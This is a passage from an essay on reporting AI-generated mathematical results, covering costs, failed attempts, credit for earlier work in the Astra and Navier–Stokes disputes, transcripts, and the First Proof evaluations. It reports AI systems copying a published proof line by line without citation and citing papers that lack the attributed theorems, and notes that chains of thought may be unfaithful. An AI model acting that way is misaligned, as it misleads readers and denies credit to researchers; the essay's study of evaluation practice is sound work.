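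This hypothetical example also includes the cost of human work. A company tries 200 problems five times each, at $200 an attempt. It solves ten of them, each on one attempt out of five. Experts spend ten hours on each of the 40 most promising drafts, and other staff spend 600 hours choosing problems, running the model and writing papers. Their time all costs $100 an hour.

| Costs included so far | Added cost | Running total | Cost per solved problem |
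|---|---|---|---|
| The ten successful attempts | $2,000 | $2,000 | $200 |
| Failed attempts at the same ten problems | $8,000 | $10,000 | $1,000 |
| All attempts at the other 190 problems | $190,000 | $200,000 | $20,000 |
| Expert checking of 40 drafts | $40,000 | $240,000 | $24,000 |
| Other staff time | $60,000 | $300,000 | $30,000 |

The company could truthfully advertise ten theorems for $2,000 in tokens, but a university would need $300,000 to repeat the project. That may still be a good price, but deciding whether to spend $300,000 is different from deciding whether to spend $2,000.

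Training costs are harder to assign, because a general model also serves millions of other users and any share charged to ten theorems would be arbitrary. thezvi argues that the price should include some of the training cost. That is right in principle, but it seems better to state that the figure excludes training than to invent a share.

The October release also leaves unclear how much time went into failed attempts. Leech and colleagues very roughly estimate that OpenAI's average of three hours of ChatGPT Pro per result cost between $100 and $1,000. If the unsolved problems also took three hours each, the 4,000 problems took 12,000 hours in total, or about 32 hours for each of the 372 that yielded a result. The true figure could be higher, because a model often stops when it finds a proof but otherwise runs until it reaches its limit.

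### What a sufficient report contains

A developer can report all of this briefly. The merged checklist already asks about the choice of problem, failed attempts and cost, and a project that covers many problems should give these details:

1. **How the developer chose the problems.** It should name the list, the date and any filter, such as an expert's guess about which problems were ripe.
2. **How many problems it tried.** This includes problems it dropped early. A problem with several parts needs a counting rule. Adamczewski and Bloom describe an earlier project that resolved nine of 353 formal statements of Erdős problems. The nine belonged to seven problems, and only four of those were unambiguously solved.
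3. **How many attempts it made at each.** The successes should appear beside the attempts, problem by problem.
4. **The stopping rule.** A limit of $300 or 72 hours, fixed in advance, is clear. A developer that stops when the results look good can inflate its success rate. If it solves three of the first ten problems and stops, it can report 30%, even if the next 90 would have produced nothing.
5. **Who or what selected the outputs.** This covers both the choice of a correct draft and the choice of which results to announce.
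6. **The total cost.** Tokens, checking and staff time should appear separately, with the prices used and a note of anything left out.

A sufficient statement for the invented project might read: "We took all 200 problems from a public list on March 1 and ran the model five times on each, with a limit of $200 per attempt. The model's own checks reduced the drafts to 40. Two mathematicians read these and accepted ten, and we are announcing all ten. Tokens cost $200,000, expert checking $40,000 and other staff time $60,000. These figures exclude training." A table of attempts for each problem could go in an appendix.

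Results from later attempts need to be reported separately. Adamczewski and Bloom gave Astra's score as two of 68 and listed apart from it the three conjectures Astra resolved in extra attempts, warning readers not to count them in the score. Reporting five of 68 under the original $300 limit would have more than doubled the apparent success rate.

### Reasons for leaving failures out

Developers rarely explain in public why they do not publish their failures. Brown's remark that OpenAI had not spent much on each problem suggests one reason, which is that a failure on a small budget doesn't show that the model can't solve the problem. This is true. Astra, for example, solved problems 548 and 571 in only one of three attempts each. But this is a reason to publish the budget beside the failure rather than to leave the failure out. OpenAI publicised the cost of its ten successes, which came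 from the same low spending.

Another possible reason is that a developer does not know which attempts failed. Someone has to read a long informal proof to find out whether it is wrong, and Google DeepMind's team could not have read answers to all 700 problems. A developer in this position can report which drafts were unread, much as Feng and colleagues kept the 12 ambiguous answers separate from the 137 wrong ones.

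Much of the work is also informal. Employees try problems on a new model out of curiosity, without planning an experiment. It would be unreasonable to expect a company to reconstruct every such trial, but software can count prompts automatically, and a company that runs a model on thousands of problems is plainly conducting an experiment. For a single surprising result, a company could say that it came from casual use and estimate how many other problems staff had tried.

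Commercial secrecy is a better reason for withholding details than for withholding totals. A list of unsolved problems could show competitors where a model is weak or what a company plans to try next. The total numbers of problems and attempts would reveal much less, and the company could publish the list later.

The remaining reason not to report failed attempts is publicity, since a success rate of 9% sounds worse than a list of successes. The October release suggests that companies have less to fear from reporting such a rate than they might think. Leech and colleagues criticised OpenAI for publishing the prompts for only ten of its proofs, but still called 372 results from 4,000 problems "insanely impressive".

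## Crediting earlier work and other people's ideas

Google DeepMind's shrinking count of new Erdős solutions shows that a success rate also depends on what other people have already done. A developer explaining where a result came from therefore has to cover earlier work, including work its staff had never heard of.

### Three routes to the same proof

Suppose a model proves a theorem about networks, and one of the lemmas in the proof also appears in a paper from 2016. The model may have retrieved the lemma from the paper during a web search or from its training data. It may have combined the lemma with ideas from other papers to make something new, without citing them. Or it may have worked out the lemma independently.

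The finished proof could be identical in all three cases. A log of web searches would show whether the model opened the paper, but not whether it had learned the lemma in training. Even finding the paper in the training data wouldn't prove that the model relied on it, because a model can derive a result without using a paper it has seen.

The route matters a great deal for judging the model. It matters less for credit, since the 2016 authors were first either way.

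### The Erdős posts of October 2025

In October 2025, Kevin Weil, OpenAI's vice president for science, wrote on X that "GPT-5 just found solutions to 10 (!) previously unsolved Erdös problems". Thomas Bloom, who runs the Erdős problems website, called this "a dramatic misrepresentation". He explained that GPT-5 had found published papers that solved the problems. The website had listed them as open only because Bloom did not know of those papers.

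Weil deleted the post. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI, who had also publicised the results, acknowledged that the model had only found solutions already in the literature, but added that searching the literature is hard.

Some of the criticism went too far in the other direction. Olson (2025), in *OpenAI’s ‘Breakthrough’ Is a Sobering Reality Check*, wrote that the model had scraped answers off the internet and "regurgitated them as its own", and Futurism's *Do the Math* compared this to copying someone else's homework. According to Bloom, GPT-5 had found papers that the person maintaining the list had missed. That was useful work, but OpenAI's staff described it incorrectly.

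### Problem 2 in First Proof's second round

Sometimes the output does show where an argument came from. Richard Schwartz, a mathematician at Brown University, contributed Problem 2 in First Proof's second round. It resembled a problem he had already solved in a published paper. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, report that three of the four AI systems they tested solved Problem 2, all by adapting the published proof.

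Several of the solutions followed the wording of Schwartz's paper, in places line by line. They reused its terms "T-patterns" and "bends" and its labels B, T, D and H, but did not cite it. Abouzaid and colleagues write that such a solution from a human "would have been flagged for plagiarism".

Two people who think of the same argument independently are very unlikely to choose the same terms and the same four letters, so the matching wording makes independent discovery hard to believe. It does not show whether the systems read Schwartz's paper during the test or had learned it in training, because they could fetch papers from the internet. If the systems had changed the labels and rephrased the sentences, Schwartz would have deserved just as much credit, but the referees would have had a harder time noticing. A developer that has a model rewrite a proof in a standard style may therefore remove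 the best evidence of the proof's origin, which is another reason to keep the first output.

The academic teams had also built citation checks into their harnesses, so an automatic check is evidently not enough. Other solutions cited papers that did not contain the results attributed to them.

### The ten Astra results

On August 1, 2026, OpenAI released the ten results that an internal version of Astra had produced, which OpenAI had priced at $2,000 in tokens. SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s Astra solves 10 long-open math problems and publishes the proofs* (2026) describes a 249-page collection of manuscripts, with Lean proofs of all ten results. Checking the Lean proofs would not show whether the manuscripts failed to cite earlier work.

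Scientific American's *OpenAI’s latest math breakthroughs commit research misconduct, experts say* reports that, within days, specialists found that two of the most exciting results relied on recent papers. One result was about sphere packing, the problem of how much of a space equal balls can fill without overlapping. Astra improved the best upper limit in spaces of very many dimensions. According to the article, its proof depends on an argument that Stephen Miller of Yeshiva University and a collaborator published in 2016, and that OpenAI presented as its own in its paper. Miller said that OpenAI had effectively plagiarised this work, that it was ignoring earlier authors "in a deliberate way", and that the pattern "points to research misconduct".

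The other result was about groups. A group is a set of operations, such as the rotations of a cube, in which doing two in a row gives another member of the set and every operation has a reverse. A group is sofic if rearrangements of a finite set of objects can imitate any finite part of its multiplication table as accurately as one likes. For more than 25 years nobody knew of a group that was not sofic. HUN-REN (2026), the Hungarian research network that employs the mathematician Gábor Kun, explains how Astra's proof uses earlier work:

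1. Kun had studied finite networks that approximate a group with a rigidity condition called Kazhdan's property (T). Kun proved that, after a negligible change, these networks split into expanders, which are networks so well connected that cutting off a large part means cutting many links.
2. Kun and Andreas Thom had proved that a good enough approximation on a single expander forces certain related groups to have good finite approximations too.
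3. Astra found a way to match up Kun's separate expanders and extract a single one, so that the theorem of Kun and Thom applies.
4. A carefully chosen copy of another known group, Thompson's group V, cannot have the approximations that the theorem requires. This contradiction means that the group Astra started from is not sofic.

The third step was new, and Thom called the result "creative and at the same time elementary". But it depended on papers from 2016 and 2019, while OpenAI had said in its announcement that the ten problems had seen "no progress on the main result for at least a decade". Willison quoted those words on the day of the release. OpenAI later removed them and now says in the announcement that each result resolves or makes substantial progress on "a long-standing open problem".

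Most readers would have taken OpenAI's original sentence to mean that the subject had stalled. Francesco Fournier-Facio, a group theorist at Cambridge, told Scientific American that the two earlier papers show it had not. OpenAI could have defended the sentence as literally true of soficity, since neither paper produced a non-sofic group.

The complaint about the soficity result concerns the announcement rather than the manuscript. HUN-REN reports that the manuscript names the theorems of Kun and of Kun and Thom as its two principal inputs. Fournier-Facio thinks that OpenAI's mathematicians tried to attribute the ideas correctly, and blames "the big PR machine" for the announcement. In the sphere-packing case the alleged fault is in the paper itself, which is more serious because later authors will take their citations from it.

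A spokesperson replied that OpenAI took responsibility for the correctness of the results and was meeting "the same standards generally expected of human mathematicians". The company planned small updates to the paper that week. It had argued in the announcement that claiming human authorship for a proof generated entirely by AI would be misleading. This is a fair position on how to divide credit between OpenAI's staff and its model, but it leaves out the credit due to Miller.

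The public evidence does not show that OpenAI left out the 2016 paper on purpose, since its staff may not have known about it. It is easier to argue that OpenAI was careless. After its unit distance proof in May, Scientific American's *OpenAI announces AI’s biggest math breakthrough yet* quoted a mathematician who had noticed "very similar ideas in the literature that weren't credited", so by August OpenAI had reason to expect the same problem in 249 pages of new proofs.

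### The Euler and Navier–Stokes dispute

A literature search could have found Miller's paper. In September a dispute arose over work that nobody had yet published.

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids move, and the Euler equations are the version without viscosity, the internal friction that smooths out motion. The prize problem asks whether a smooth flow can "blow up", meaning its speed grows without limit in finite time. The official statement has four versions. Proving A or B would show that flows stay smooth, and proving C or D would show that they can blow up. C and D allow a smooth outside force to push the fluid.

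Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed a way to construct blow-ups with such forces. Tristan Buckmaster of New York University and Levent Alpöge of Anthropic extended this method, in what Buckmaster describes as a personal collaboration. According to their account, which Willison (2026) summarises in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, they worked for almost a year, used Claude and OpenAI's Codex extensively, and had a breakthrough on August 15. On the night of September 7 they released a proof that solutions to the Euler equations can blow up under a smooth force. OpenAI announced its Navier–Stokes proof about 12 hours later, according to Quanta Magazine.

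OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) is more detailed than most announcements. On September 1, staff heard rumours that two Millennium problems had been solved, and they set a new internal model to work on all the open ones. They gave some groups of agents versions A and B of the Navier–Stokes problem and gave other groups versions C and D. They also assigned easier problems, and in about 50 hours nearly 100 agents found a blow-up for the Euler equations with no external force.

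Staff then gave the agents a good deal of guidance. They moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes, gave them the Euler solution and used Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups. The successful group had about 10,000 agents and finished on September 5, about 88 hours after the first agents started. Buckmaster says that OpenAI first told him the model had received only the problem statement, and that he learned the fuller story during a call.

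The table separates the two sides' accounts from what outsiders can confirm. It draws on OpenAI's announcement and on eChai Ventures' *The Navier-Stokes Week* (2026), which collects the participants' public statements in order.

| Question | OpenAI | Buckmaster and Alpöge | What outsiders can confirm |
|---|---|---|---|
| What started the work? | A rumour that it later realised was about the pair | The first prompt came after information about their work had reached OpenAI | Both sides agree that a rumour came first, but not what it contained |
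| Are the methods alike? | The proofs "differ significantly", and its Euler result uses no force | Buckmaster regarded the use of a force as a warning sign; Alpöge thought the proof resembled another Euler proof they had | Both sides' published proofs |
| Did OpenAI use their drafts? | Nobody saw their work before publication, but de-identified data may have helped train its models | They put their drafts into Codex throughout; Buckmaster does not know whether OpenAI used them | OpenAI's general rules on user data; no public evidence about these drafts |
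| What did OpenAI offer them? | A simultaneous release, recognition of their priority and access to its prompts | Buckmaster says that Bubeck twice asked to leave Alpöge off a paper because Alpöge works at Anthropic | That the two sides talked; no independent account of the calls |

Bubeck called the allegations about him "false and inflammatory". Alpöge, who was not on the calls, has since said he heard part of the conversation from the hallway, including an offer of a Millennium Prize if he came off the paper. The Next Web's *The mathematicians published machine-checkable proofs* reports that OpenAI disputes Buckmaster's account of the episode and that the allegations about the calls remain unverified.

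How much the rumour helped OpenAI depends on whether it included more than the news that someone had succeeded. Hearing that the solution used a smooth force would have suggested a method. Elliot Glazer, who runs mathematics at Epoch AI, tried to trace the rumour and found that none of the OpenAI staff spreading it could point to a source outside the company. He also heard that the original version had Claude proving Navier–Stokes "true", presumably meaning that flows stay smooth, which would have misled OpenAI. But Glazer's information was second-hand, and other versions may have reached the team.

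OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attributed the idea to "rumors on the internet". In *A Modest Proposal*, the mathematician Peter Woit (2026) explains that he could find no online rumour from as early as September 1, and that the first one he found dates from September 4. OpenAI could clear this up by saying who heard what, and when.

Buckmaster's suspicion about the force is understandable, because he knew of almost nobody else using that approach. But versions C and D both mention a force, so agents working on them had a reason to try one even without a leak. The prompts would show whether OpenAI suggested more than this, but its announcement describes them without reproducing them.

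Similar methods are weak evidence of copying here because the two groups shared a published source. Scientific American's *OpenAI claims blockbuster math breakthrough amid swirl of controversy* reports that OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof followed a similar method to Buckmaster and Alpöge's, though Bubeck said that its Euler proof used totally different means. OpenAI's agents could read a stored copy of the internet, which may well have included Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa's papers. Alpöge's comparison with an unpublished proof would be stronger evidence, but he made it after a first look, and outsiders could not check it without seeing that proof.

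The best-documented fault concerns those published papers. Relying on memory and the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages, Riehl (2026) found that OpenAI replaced its paper on the evening of September 8. The first version was a page shorter and did not cite Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa. *OpenAI says AI solved a $1 million math problem* (Popular AI, 2026) confirms that the later version discusses their research. Buckmaster had credited them with the basic idea from the start and said that Martínez-Zoroa deserved a Fields Medal.

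### When outside researchers have used the developer's tools

The question about Codex is the hardest to settle. Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, told reporters that no person or AI system had searched user data to solve the problem. That rules out someone looking up the drafts, but the model could still have learned from them in training. OpenAI wrote that this was unlikely, but that it could not rule out that "de-identified data derived from their usage of our products" had helped improve its models.

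Removing names from a draft protects its authors' privacy but leaves the mathematics intact. A few conversations would be a tiny part of a model's training data, so any effect may have been negligible. They could matter more if they contained a technique that appeared almost nowhere else.

OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance* states that the company may train on what individuals type into ChatGPT and Codex unless they opt out. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports that OpenAI does not train on business customers' data by default. Which rule applied to Buckmaster and Alpöge depends on their accounts and settings, which neither side seems to have made public.

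After the announcement, Buckmaster pointed to OpenAI's statement that it had been training the new model since August 28, which was after his breakthrough, and asked, "Is it ethical to use customer's data to try to scoop their customer?" But the training data could have been collected much earlier than that, and OpenAI has not said when it was collected.

Andreas Thom, whose theorem with Kun is used in the soficity proof, has made a similar complaint. Notebookcheck's *Plainly dishonest* reports that Thom has asked whether his private ChatGPT sessions contributed to the proof, and says that OpenAI gave him a misleading answer. OpenAI had not publicly responded to his posts. The resemblance between Thom's ideas and Astra's proof is not good evidence of whether his sessions contributed, because the proof openly uses his published theorem.

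Woit wants developers to say which agents and training data they used, what prompts they gave and when. For a problem that outsiders have worked on with the developer's own tools, a useful disclosure would include:

- when staff first heard about the outside work, from whom, and whether they learned anything about the method
- the time of the first prompt, and the point in the transcript where the main idea first appears
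- whether the model's training data included user conversations, from which kinds of account and up to what date
- whether staff or agents could search user data during the work, and what the access logs show

The third item has to cover every version of the model, since OpenAI switched to a further-trained version partway through the Navier–Stokes work.

A developer can't be expected to know which of its users are working on a given problem, because it would have to read their conversations to find out. That would be a worse intrusion than the one it was trying to rule out. The developer can report the general facts about its training data without such a search. If particular researchers then raise a concern, they can consent to a search for their own drafts, preferably by someone independent who can keep both the drafts and the training data confidential.

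Disputes like this are older than AI. In a comment on Woit's post, Peter Shor recalls a researcher who heard about someone else's problem and general approach, and soon afterwards posted a similar result. But AI developers can put far more resources into following up what they hear. OpenAI told reporters that solving Navier–Stokes had cost "millions of dollars". A rumour might save a professor some time, while a developer can respond to it by setting 10,000 agents to work on the problem. Researchers who put unpublished ideas into a developer's tools therefore have reason to ask about this before they start, even if the developer never looks at their data.

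### Steps in an adequate novelty check

No search can prove that an idea is new, but a developer can do these things before it announces a result:

1. **Search for the parts as well as the theorem.** The search should cover each main lemma and the method. Miller's complaint was about an argument inside a proof, which a search for the final theorem could easily miss.
2. **Treat "open" as a claim to check.** A list of open problems reflects what its maintainer has read. The same result may exist in other terminology, as a special case of a broader theorem, or in a thesis.
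3. **Use both models and people.** Models can find papers that specialists have missed. While choosing problems for the second round, First Proof's organisers dropped one after a model's search turned up a paper from which the answer followed quickly. A person should then open every cited paper and confirm that it contains the result.
4. **Compare the first output with the closest papers.** Shared labels, unusual terms and the same order of steps can reveal a source, as they did with Problem 2.
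5. **Ask the people most likely to know.** These include the authors of the closest papers. Specialists needed only days to find the earlier work behind the Astra results, so a short delay would probably have been enough.
6. **Record what the model and staff could have known.** This means the model's searches, the dates of its training data, and any rumours or unpublished work that reached the team.
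7. **Claim only what the search supports.** "We found no earlier proof in these databases as of July 25, and Lemma 3 uses an argument from a 2016 paper" is easier to defend than "no progress for a decade". Whoever checked the paper should also check the press release.
8. **Date every correction and keep the old version.** Readers should not need a web archive to find out that a company added a citation after its announcement.

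## What full transcripts show, and why some evaluators run the tests themselves

Developers usually describe guidance, failures and sources in a summary written after the work has succeeded. Outsiders need a transcript to check such a summary. Transcripts can have gaps too, so some evaluators prefer to run the models themselves.

### An invented transcript

We could prove the earlier invented conjecture, that a network of n points never has more than 3n links, by showing that every such network has a point with at most three links. Deleting that point removes at most three links and leaves a smaller network of the same kind. Repeating this until no points remain removes every link, so the original network had at most 3n.

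Suppose the company gives this summary: "The model proved the conjecture by deleting points with at most three links, which it found at the ends of longest paths. A mathematician helped to correct one lemma." A longest path visits as many points as possible without repeating any. The transcript might contain these entries:

| Time | Source | Entry |
|---|---|---|
| 0 h 00 min | Employee | States the conjecture and suggests removing a point that has few links |
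| 0 h 50 min | Attempts 1 to 50 | 38 attempts follow the suggestion, but none can show that a point with at most three links always exists |
| 2 h 10 min | Attempt 17 | Looks at the last point of a longest path and argues that it has at most three links |
| 2 h 20 min | Harness | Copies this argument into nine other attempts |
| 4 h 30 min | Checking model | Rejects 44 drafts and passes six, all of which use the argument from attempt 17 |
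| 5 h 40 min | Staff mathematician | Points out that Lemma 2 fails when n = 4 and says to assume that the network is connected |
| 6 h 05 min | Draft 3 | Treats each connected piece separately and completes the proof |

Nothing in the summary is false, but a reader of the transcript would divide the credit differently. The employee proposed the plan of deleting points. The longest path, which made the plan work, first appears in attempt 17. A reader can search everything before 2 h 10 min to confirm that no person, harness prompt or web page had mentioned it.

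The correction also mattered more than readers of the summary would think. The checking model had approved six drafts with the same faulty lemma, so without the mathematician the company would have had no correct proof.

The harness had copied the argument in all six surviving drafts from a single attempt, but someone who saw only those drafts might think the model had found it six times. Only one attempt in fifty had found it by then, and nobody can know how many others would have done so without the copying. Someone who gave the model the same prompt once would probably have got nothing useful.

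### The unit distance disproof

In May 2026 OpenAI released some evidence of this kind with its disproof of the Erdős unit distance conjecture. The conjecture concerns how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. A square grid gives about 2n pairs. In 1946 Erdős found a rescaled grid that does slightly better, and he conjectured that no arrangement could do much better. OpenAI's model proved that, for infinitely many values of n, some arrangement has at least n^(1 + δ) pairs, where δ is a fixed positive number.

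OpenAI (2026) published the proof with an abridged chain of thought. In the companion paper *Remarks on the Disproof of the Unit Distance Conjecture*, nine outside mathematicians (Alon, Bloom and colleagues) simplify the argument and comment on it. The table compares OpenAI's announcement with what a full record would contain.

| Item | In the announcement | Not in the announcement |
|---|---|---|
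| Model | "New general-purpose reasoning model", used internally | Name, version and settings |
| Prompt | Nothing | Full text, including whether it asked for a counterexample |
| Harness | A statement that the model was not scaffolded to search through proof strategies | The software and tools it did use |
| Chain of thought | Abridged version | The complete text and the rule for cutting it |
| Attempts | Success rates on this problem with different amounts of computing | How many other Erdős problems OpenAI tried, and the results |

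OpenAI calls the chain-of-thought document "abridged", so it is not the raw text. OpenAI does not specify in the announcement whether it only cut passages or also reworded the rest, or whether a person or a model did the editing. Alon and colleagues explain in a footnote that the model generated the mathematics of the proof in one shot and that people then used Codex to improve the exposition.

Even an abridged chain of thought can be useful. Alon and colleagues quote a passage in which the model considers arrangements whose coordinates solve polynomial equations of enormous degree. The passage suggests that this complexity might be a source of counterexamples and adds, "Number fields deserve a closer look." A number field is a number system made by adding solutions of a polynomial equation to the ordinary fractions. The eventual proof uses an infinite sequence of these fields, so the passage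 shows a step towards its central idea. Without the prompt and the missing text, readers cannot tell whether number fields had come up earlier, or how many other approaches the model had dropped by then.

The document also left the experts unsure why the model based the sequence of fields on the number 3 rather than 2. Mathematicians can use either, and Alon and colleagues find 2 slightly simpler to work with. They found only one line about the choice, which mentions possible "nuisances" with 2.

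Timothy Gowers, one of the nine, proposes measuring the difficulty of a proof by the shortest set of hints that would let an expert reconstruct it. This gives a way to think about how much a prompt could have contributed. For this proof, his first hints are to look for a counterexample and to generalise the best known construction. The next, which he got from Will Sawin, is to try number fields of increasing degree while keeping certain other quantities bounded. More hints might be necessary, but Gowers guesses that the full list is fairly short.

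On this measure, a request for a counterexample would have been a valuable hint, and one of the few needed. Gowers had thought a little about the problem and had never considered trying to disprove the conjecture. The missing prompt therefore seems a more serious gap than the missing parts of the chain of thought.

OpenAI deserves credit for measuring the success rate on this problem after it verified the first proof. Repeated successes are much better evidence of a model's ability than a single success, though readers would need the prompt to know exactly what OpenAI repeated.

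The companion paper is strong evidence that the proof is correct, but weaker evidence that the model worked alone. Gowers writes that the model had no human help after it received the problem. But Daniel Litt, another of the nine, says OpenAI staff asked him to check whether the proof was correct, which he could do without having seen the run.

### Where transcripts fall short

A published transcript can be accurate and still leave out an earlier session that shaped the result. Suppose a researcher spends a week discussing a problem with a model and learns which method works. The researcher then opens a new conversation, writes a prompt based on what they learned, and gets a proof in an hour. Publishing only the second conversation would make the model look far more independent than it was. A developer can reduce this risk by listing every session on the problem, with dates, from the start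 of the project.

Users may also be unable to save the model's actual reasoning. OpenAI explained in its 2024 system card for o1, an early reasoning model, that a separate model summarised the chain of thought for ChatGPT users, so even a complete saved conversation would include only a summary of the reasoning. Developers can see the raw text but often publish something shorter. Leech and colleagues object that OpenAI called the ten documents in its October release "reasoning traces" when they were compressed summaries. A summary can leave out dead ends and make a lucky guess look like the next logical step.

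Even raw reasoning may not show how the model reached its answer. OpenAI warned in the o1 system card that chains of thought might not be "fully legible and faithful". For example, a model might recall a lemma from its training data but write out a derivation as if it had just worked the lemma out. Gowers raises the possibility that, for the unit distance proof, a lot of "actual thought" lies behind each visible step.

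The text still has some value. A model working on a long proof probably has to write down many intermediate results to use later, so the text likely reflects much of the work. It is less reliable as evidence of where a single idea came from. The messages that people sent to the model don't have this problem, because they simply record what someone typed. They are the most important part of the transcript for judging human guidance.

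The length of full transcripts is a practical obstacle to reading them. In the second round of First Proof, four systems generated about 118 million tokens of output and reasoning on ten problems. If a token is about three-quarters of a word, a person reading 250 words a minute for eight hours a day would need about two years to read it all. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro accounted for less than half a million of these tokens, which would take about three days. Both estimates are low because mathematics takes longer to read.

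Software can search a long transcript for the first use of a term, but an idea may first appear under another name. A developer could publish an index of every human message, the first appearance of each main idea, and each major correction. Readers could then check those passages in the full text.

A company could also post a digital fingerprint of its log when the run ends, so that outsiders could detect later changes. But the company could still leave a session out of the log, so some evaluators control the run themselves.

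### From requesting transcripts to running the systems

*Mathematicians launch First Proof, a first-of-its-kind math exam for AI* (Howlett, 2026) describes First Proof as a response to companies that claimed mathematical results without being transparent about them. In *First Proof*, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues (2026) asked everyone who tried the first round's problems to share a complete transcript if possible. They kept their own solutions encrypted until the deadline so that no one could copy them.

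OpenAI reported human supervision, which Silicon Reckoner's *The Future of Math Research in the Age of AI* describes as strictly against the rules, but the organisers could not enforce them. According to Harvard's Faculty of Arts and Sciences, the organisers found some solutions nearly impossible to check. In some cases it was also hard to tell how much of the work the AI had done and how much came from mathematicians guiding it.

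The organisers then separated public experimentation from formal testing. They planned a community experiment that began on June 17 with two new problems and continued with several more over the following weeks. Abouzaid and colleagues asked participants for a complete transcript that showed exactly what people had contributed, and for figures on computing use, such as how many tokens a system needed or what they cost. They said they would not verify correctness or autonomy, and wanted the transcripts to help people interpret the solutions in a public discussion.

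For the formal test, which they called the second batch, they ran every system themselves. They describe the systems' autonomy as "not verified" in the first round and "near-guaranteed" in the second.

### How the second round worked

Mathematicians in a range of fields contributed ten problems that they had solved but not published, each with a proof of at most eight pages. They agreed not to work for AI companies during the project, and not to discuss the problems with AI systems except in a controlled setting where the provider kept no data. Each also wrote a statement in advance about the proof's novelty, strategy and difficulty.

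In April the organisers tested several leading models on candidate problems, with a 30-minute limit. None of the models solved any of the ten problems the organisers eventually chose. The final scores may therefore understate how well AI would do on a random selection of lemmas from current research.

To take part, a team had to submit a system that used only publicly available models. It also had to let First Proof publish its code, outputs and logs. The test itself had these steps:

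1. First Proof started a new cloud computer for each system, on its own account, and copied the team's code onto it.
2. It gave every system the same file containing the ten problems.
3. The system had up to 24 hours to return ten solutions, with no further interaction. It could call the models and fetch some material, such as research papers, from the internet.
4. First Proof collected the outputs and logs and shut the computer down.

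OpenAI supplied one prompt for ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, and the organisers used it for all ten problems. It contains instructions to write a rigorous proof with careful lemmas and citations, and to "work very hard". Unlike the prompt for the cycle double cover conjecture, it contains no specialist knowledge.

"Near-guaranteed" seems the right description. Nobody from the teams could message the cloud computers, and anyone can inspect the code for hidden advice. But the models ran on their developers' computers, so a developer could in principle have seen the problems. There is no sign that any did, and secretly writing research-level proofs within 24 hours would have been difficult.

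First Proof recruited 30 expert referees, who met at Harvard on June 4 and 5. Two or three of them read each solution without knowing which system had produced it. The editors then rated the solution essentially flawless, needing minor revisions, needing major revisions, or rejected. The first two ratings counted as a pass. A correct and comprehensible proof could not fail for poor writing or citations, so three solutions to Problem 2 passed despite closely following a published paper without proper credit.

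The referees were needed because wrong proofs can look convincing. For Problem 4, which Larry Guth contributed, ChatGPT 5.5 Pro cited an earlier paper by Guth for a theorem almost identical to the one it had to prove. The rest of the proof followed easily from the cited theorem, but Guth's paper contains no such theorem.

Problem 5 asks whether a heat equation with random noise can have more than one long-run equilibrium. The contributors had needed four to five weeks to prove that it cannot, and had described their method in an advance statement. ProofCouncil, a harness built by a team mostly from ETH Zürich, used a different method and proved a somewhat stronger intermediate result. All three referees rated its solution essentially flawless. The difference between its method and the one in the advance statement is good evidence that the system did not simply recover the contributors' proof.

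### Results and costs of the second round

The four systems produced 39 solutions, and 17 passed. At least one system passed on seven of the ten problems. On two others, the best solution needed major revisions, and no system made substantial progress on Problem 4.

| System | Main model | Solutions that passed | Computing cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | GPT-5.5 Pro | 6 of 9 | $3,186 |
| UCLA Moonshot Harness | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $4,799 |
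| ChatGPT 5.5 Pro | GPT-5.5 Pro | 5 of 10 | $117 |
| Momus, from Princeton | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 of 10 | $1,014 (estimated) |

Abouzaid and colleagues conclude that an academic team can use a harness to improve on a model's results, but at a substantial cost. ProofCouncil's result supports this. It gave passing answers to one more problem than ChatGPT 5.5 Pro, at about 27 times the price. The UCLA harness cost 41 times as much as ChatGPT 5.5 Pro but gave passing answers to only the same five problems. Each system had only one run, so luck could account for a difference of a problem or two.

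Technical faults also affected the scores. Errors in OpenAI's service prevented ProofCouncil from returning a solution to Problem 6. ChatGPT 5.5 Pro solved it on a separate retry, and Abouzaid and colleagues think ProofCouncil would plausibly have solved it too. That would explain why Scientific American's *AI scores a ‘C–’ on its hardest math test yet* credits the best system with "six or seven" problems. The Princeton team reported that timeouts or similar faults had corrupted at least four of its system's calls to the model, so the system's score may be a poor measure of Gemini's ability.

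Developers who run their own tests can repeat a run that fails for technical reasons without reporting it. First Proof reported both the missing solution and the retry, so readers can decide how to count them.

The computing costs leave out most of the human work. Ten groups of mathematicians had to prepare problems and withhold their solutions from publication, and 30 referees had to read the answers. First Proof gave each referee modest research funding. It paid for the work partly with unrestricted donations, including some from OpenAI and Anthropic, and did not use company donations to pay its editors or directors. Taking money from companies whose systems it may test is a potential conflict of interest, but anonymous grading and published referee reports make favouritism harder to hide.

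Nature described First Proof's second round as the first test to combine research-level questions, problems absent from the models' training data and formal grading by mathematicians. For Epoch AI's FrontierMath Erdős test, Adamczewski and Bloom ran every model themselves in the same published harness, partly because companies had not published the prompts and interactions behind their announcements. Lean checks the answers to the test's open problems, so the test needs neither secret solutions nor referees, but the problems are public and the training data may include related work. First Proof is better at testing ordinary written proofs, while FrontierMath Erdős can use problems that nobody has solved.

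### The third round

First Proof (2026) repeated the exercise between October 2 and 5 with ten new problems, proofs of up to 12 pages and five systems. Each system again had 24 hours and no human input. Thirty reviewers met the following week, and the results came out on October 14.

The reviewers now scored correctness, exposition and credit for earlier work separately. Scores could be negative, so a system could do better by withholding an answer that was likely to be wrong. *Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that the correctness scale ran from −1 to 1, with 0.5 or more counting as correct.

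| System | Developer | Models | Correct answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| ProofCouncil | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and several others | 9 |
| GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 7 |
| MerLean | Academic team | GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol | 4 |
| Siege | Anthropic | Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 |
| Humanize | Independent team | Kimi K3, an open-weight model | 0 |

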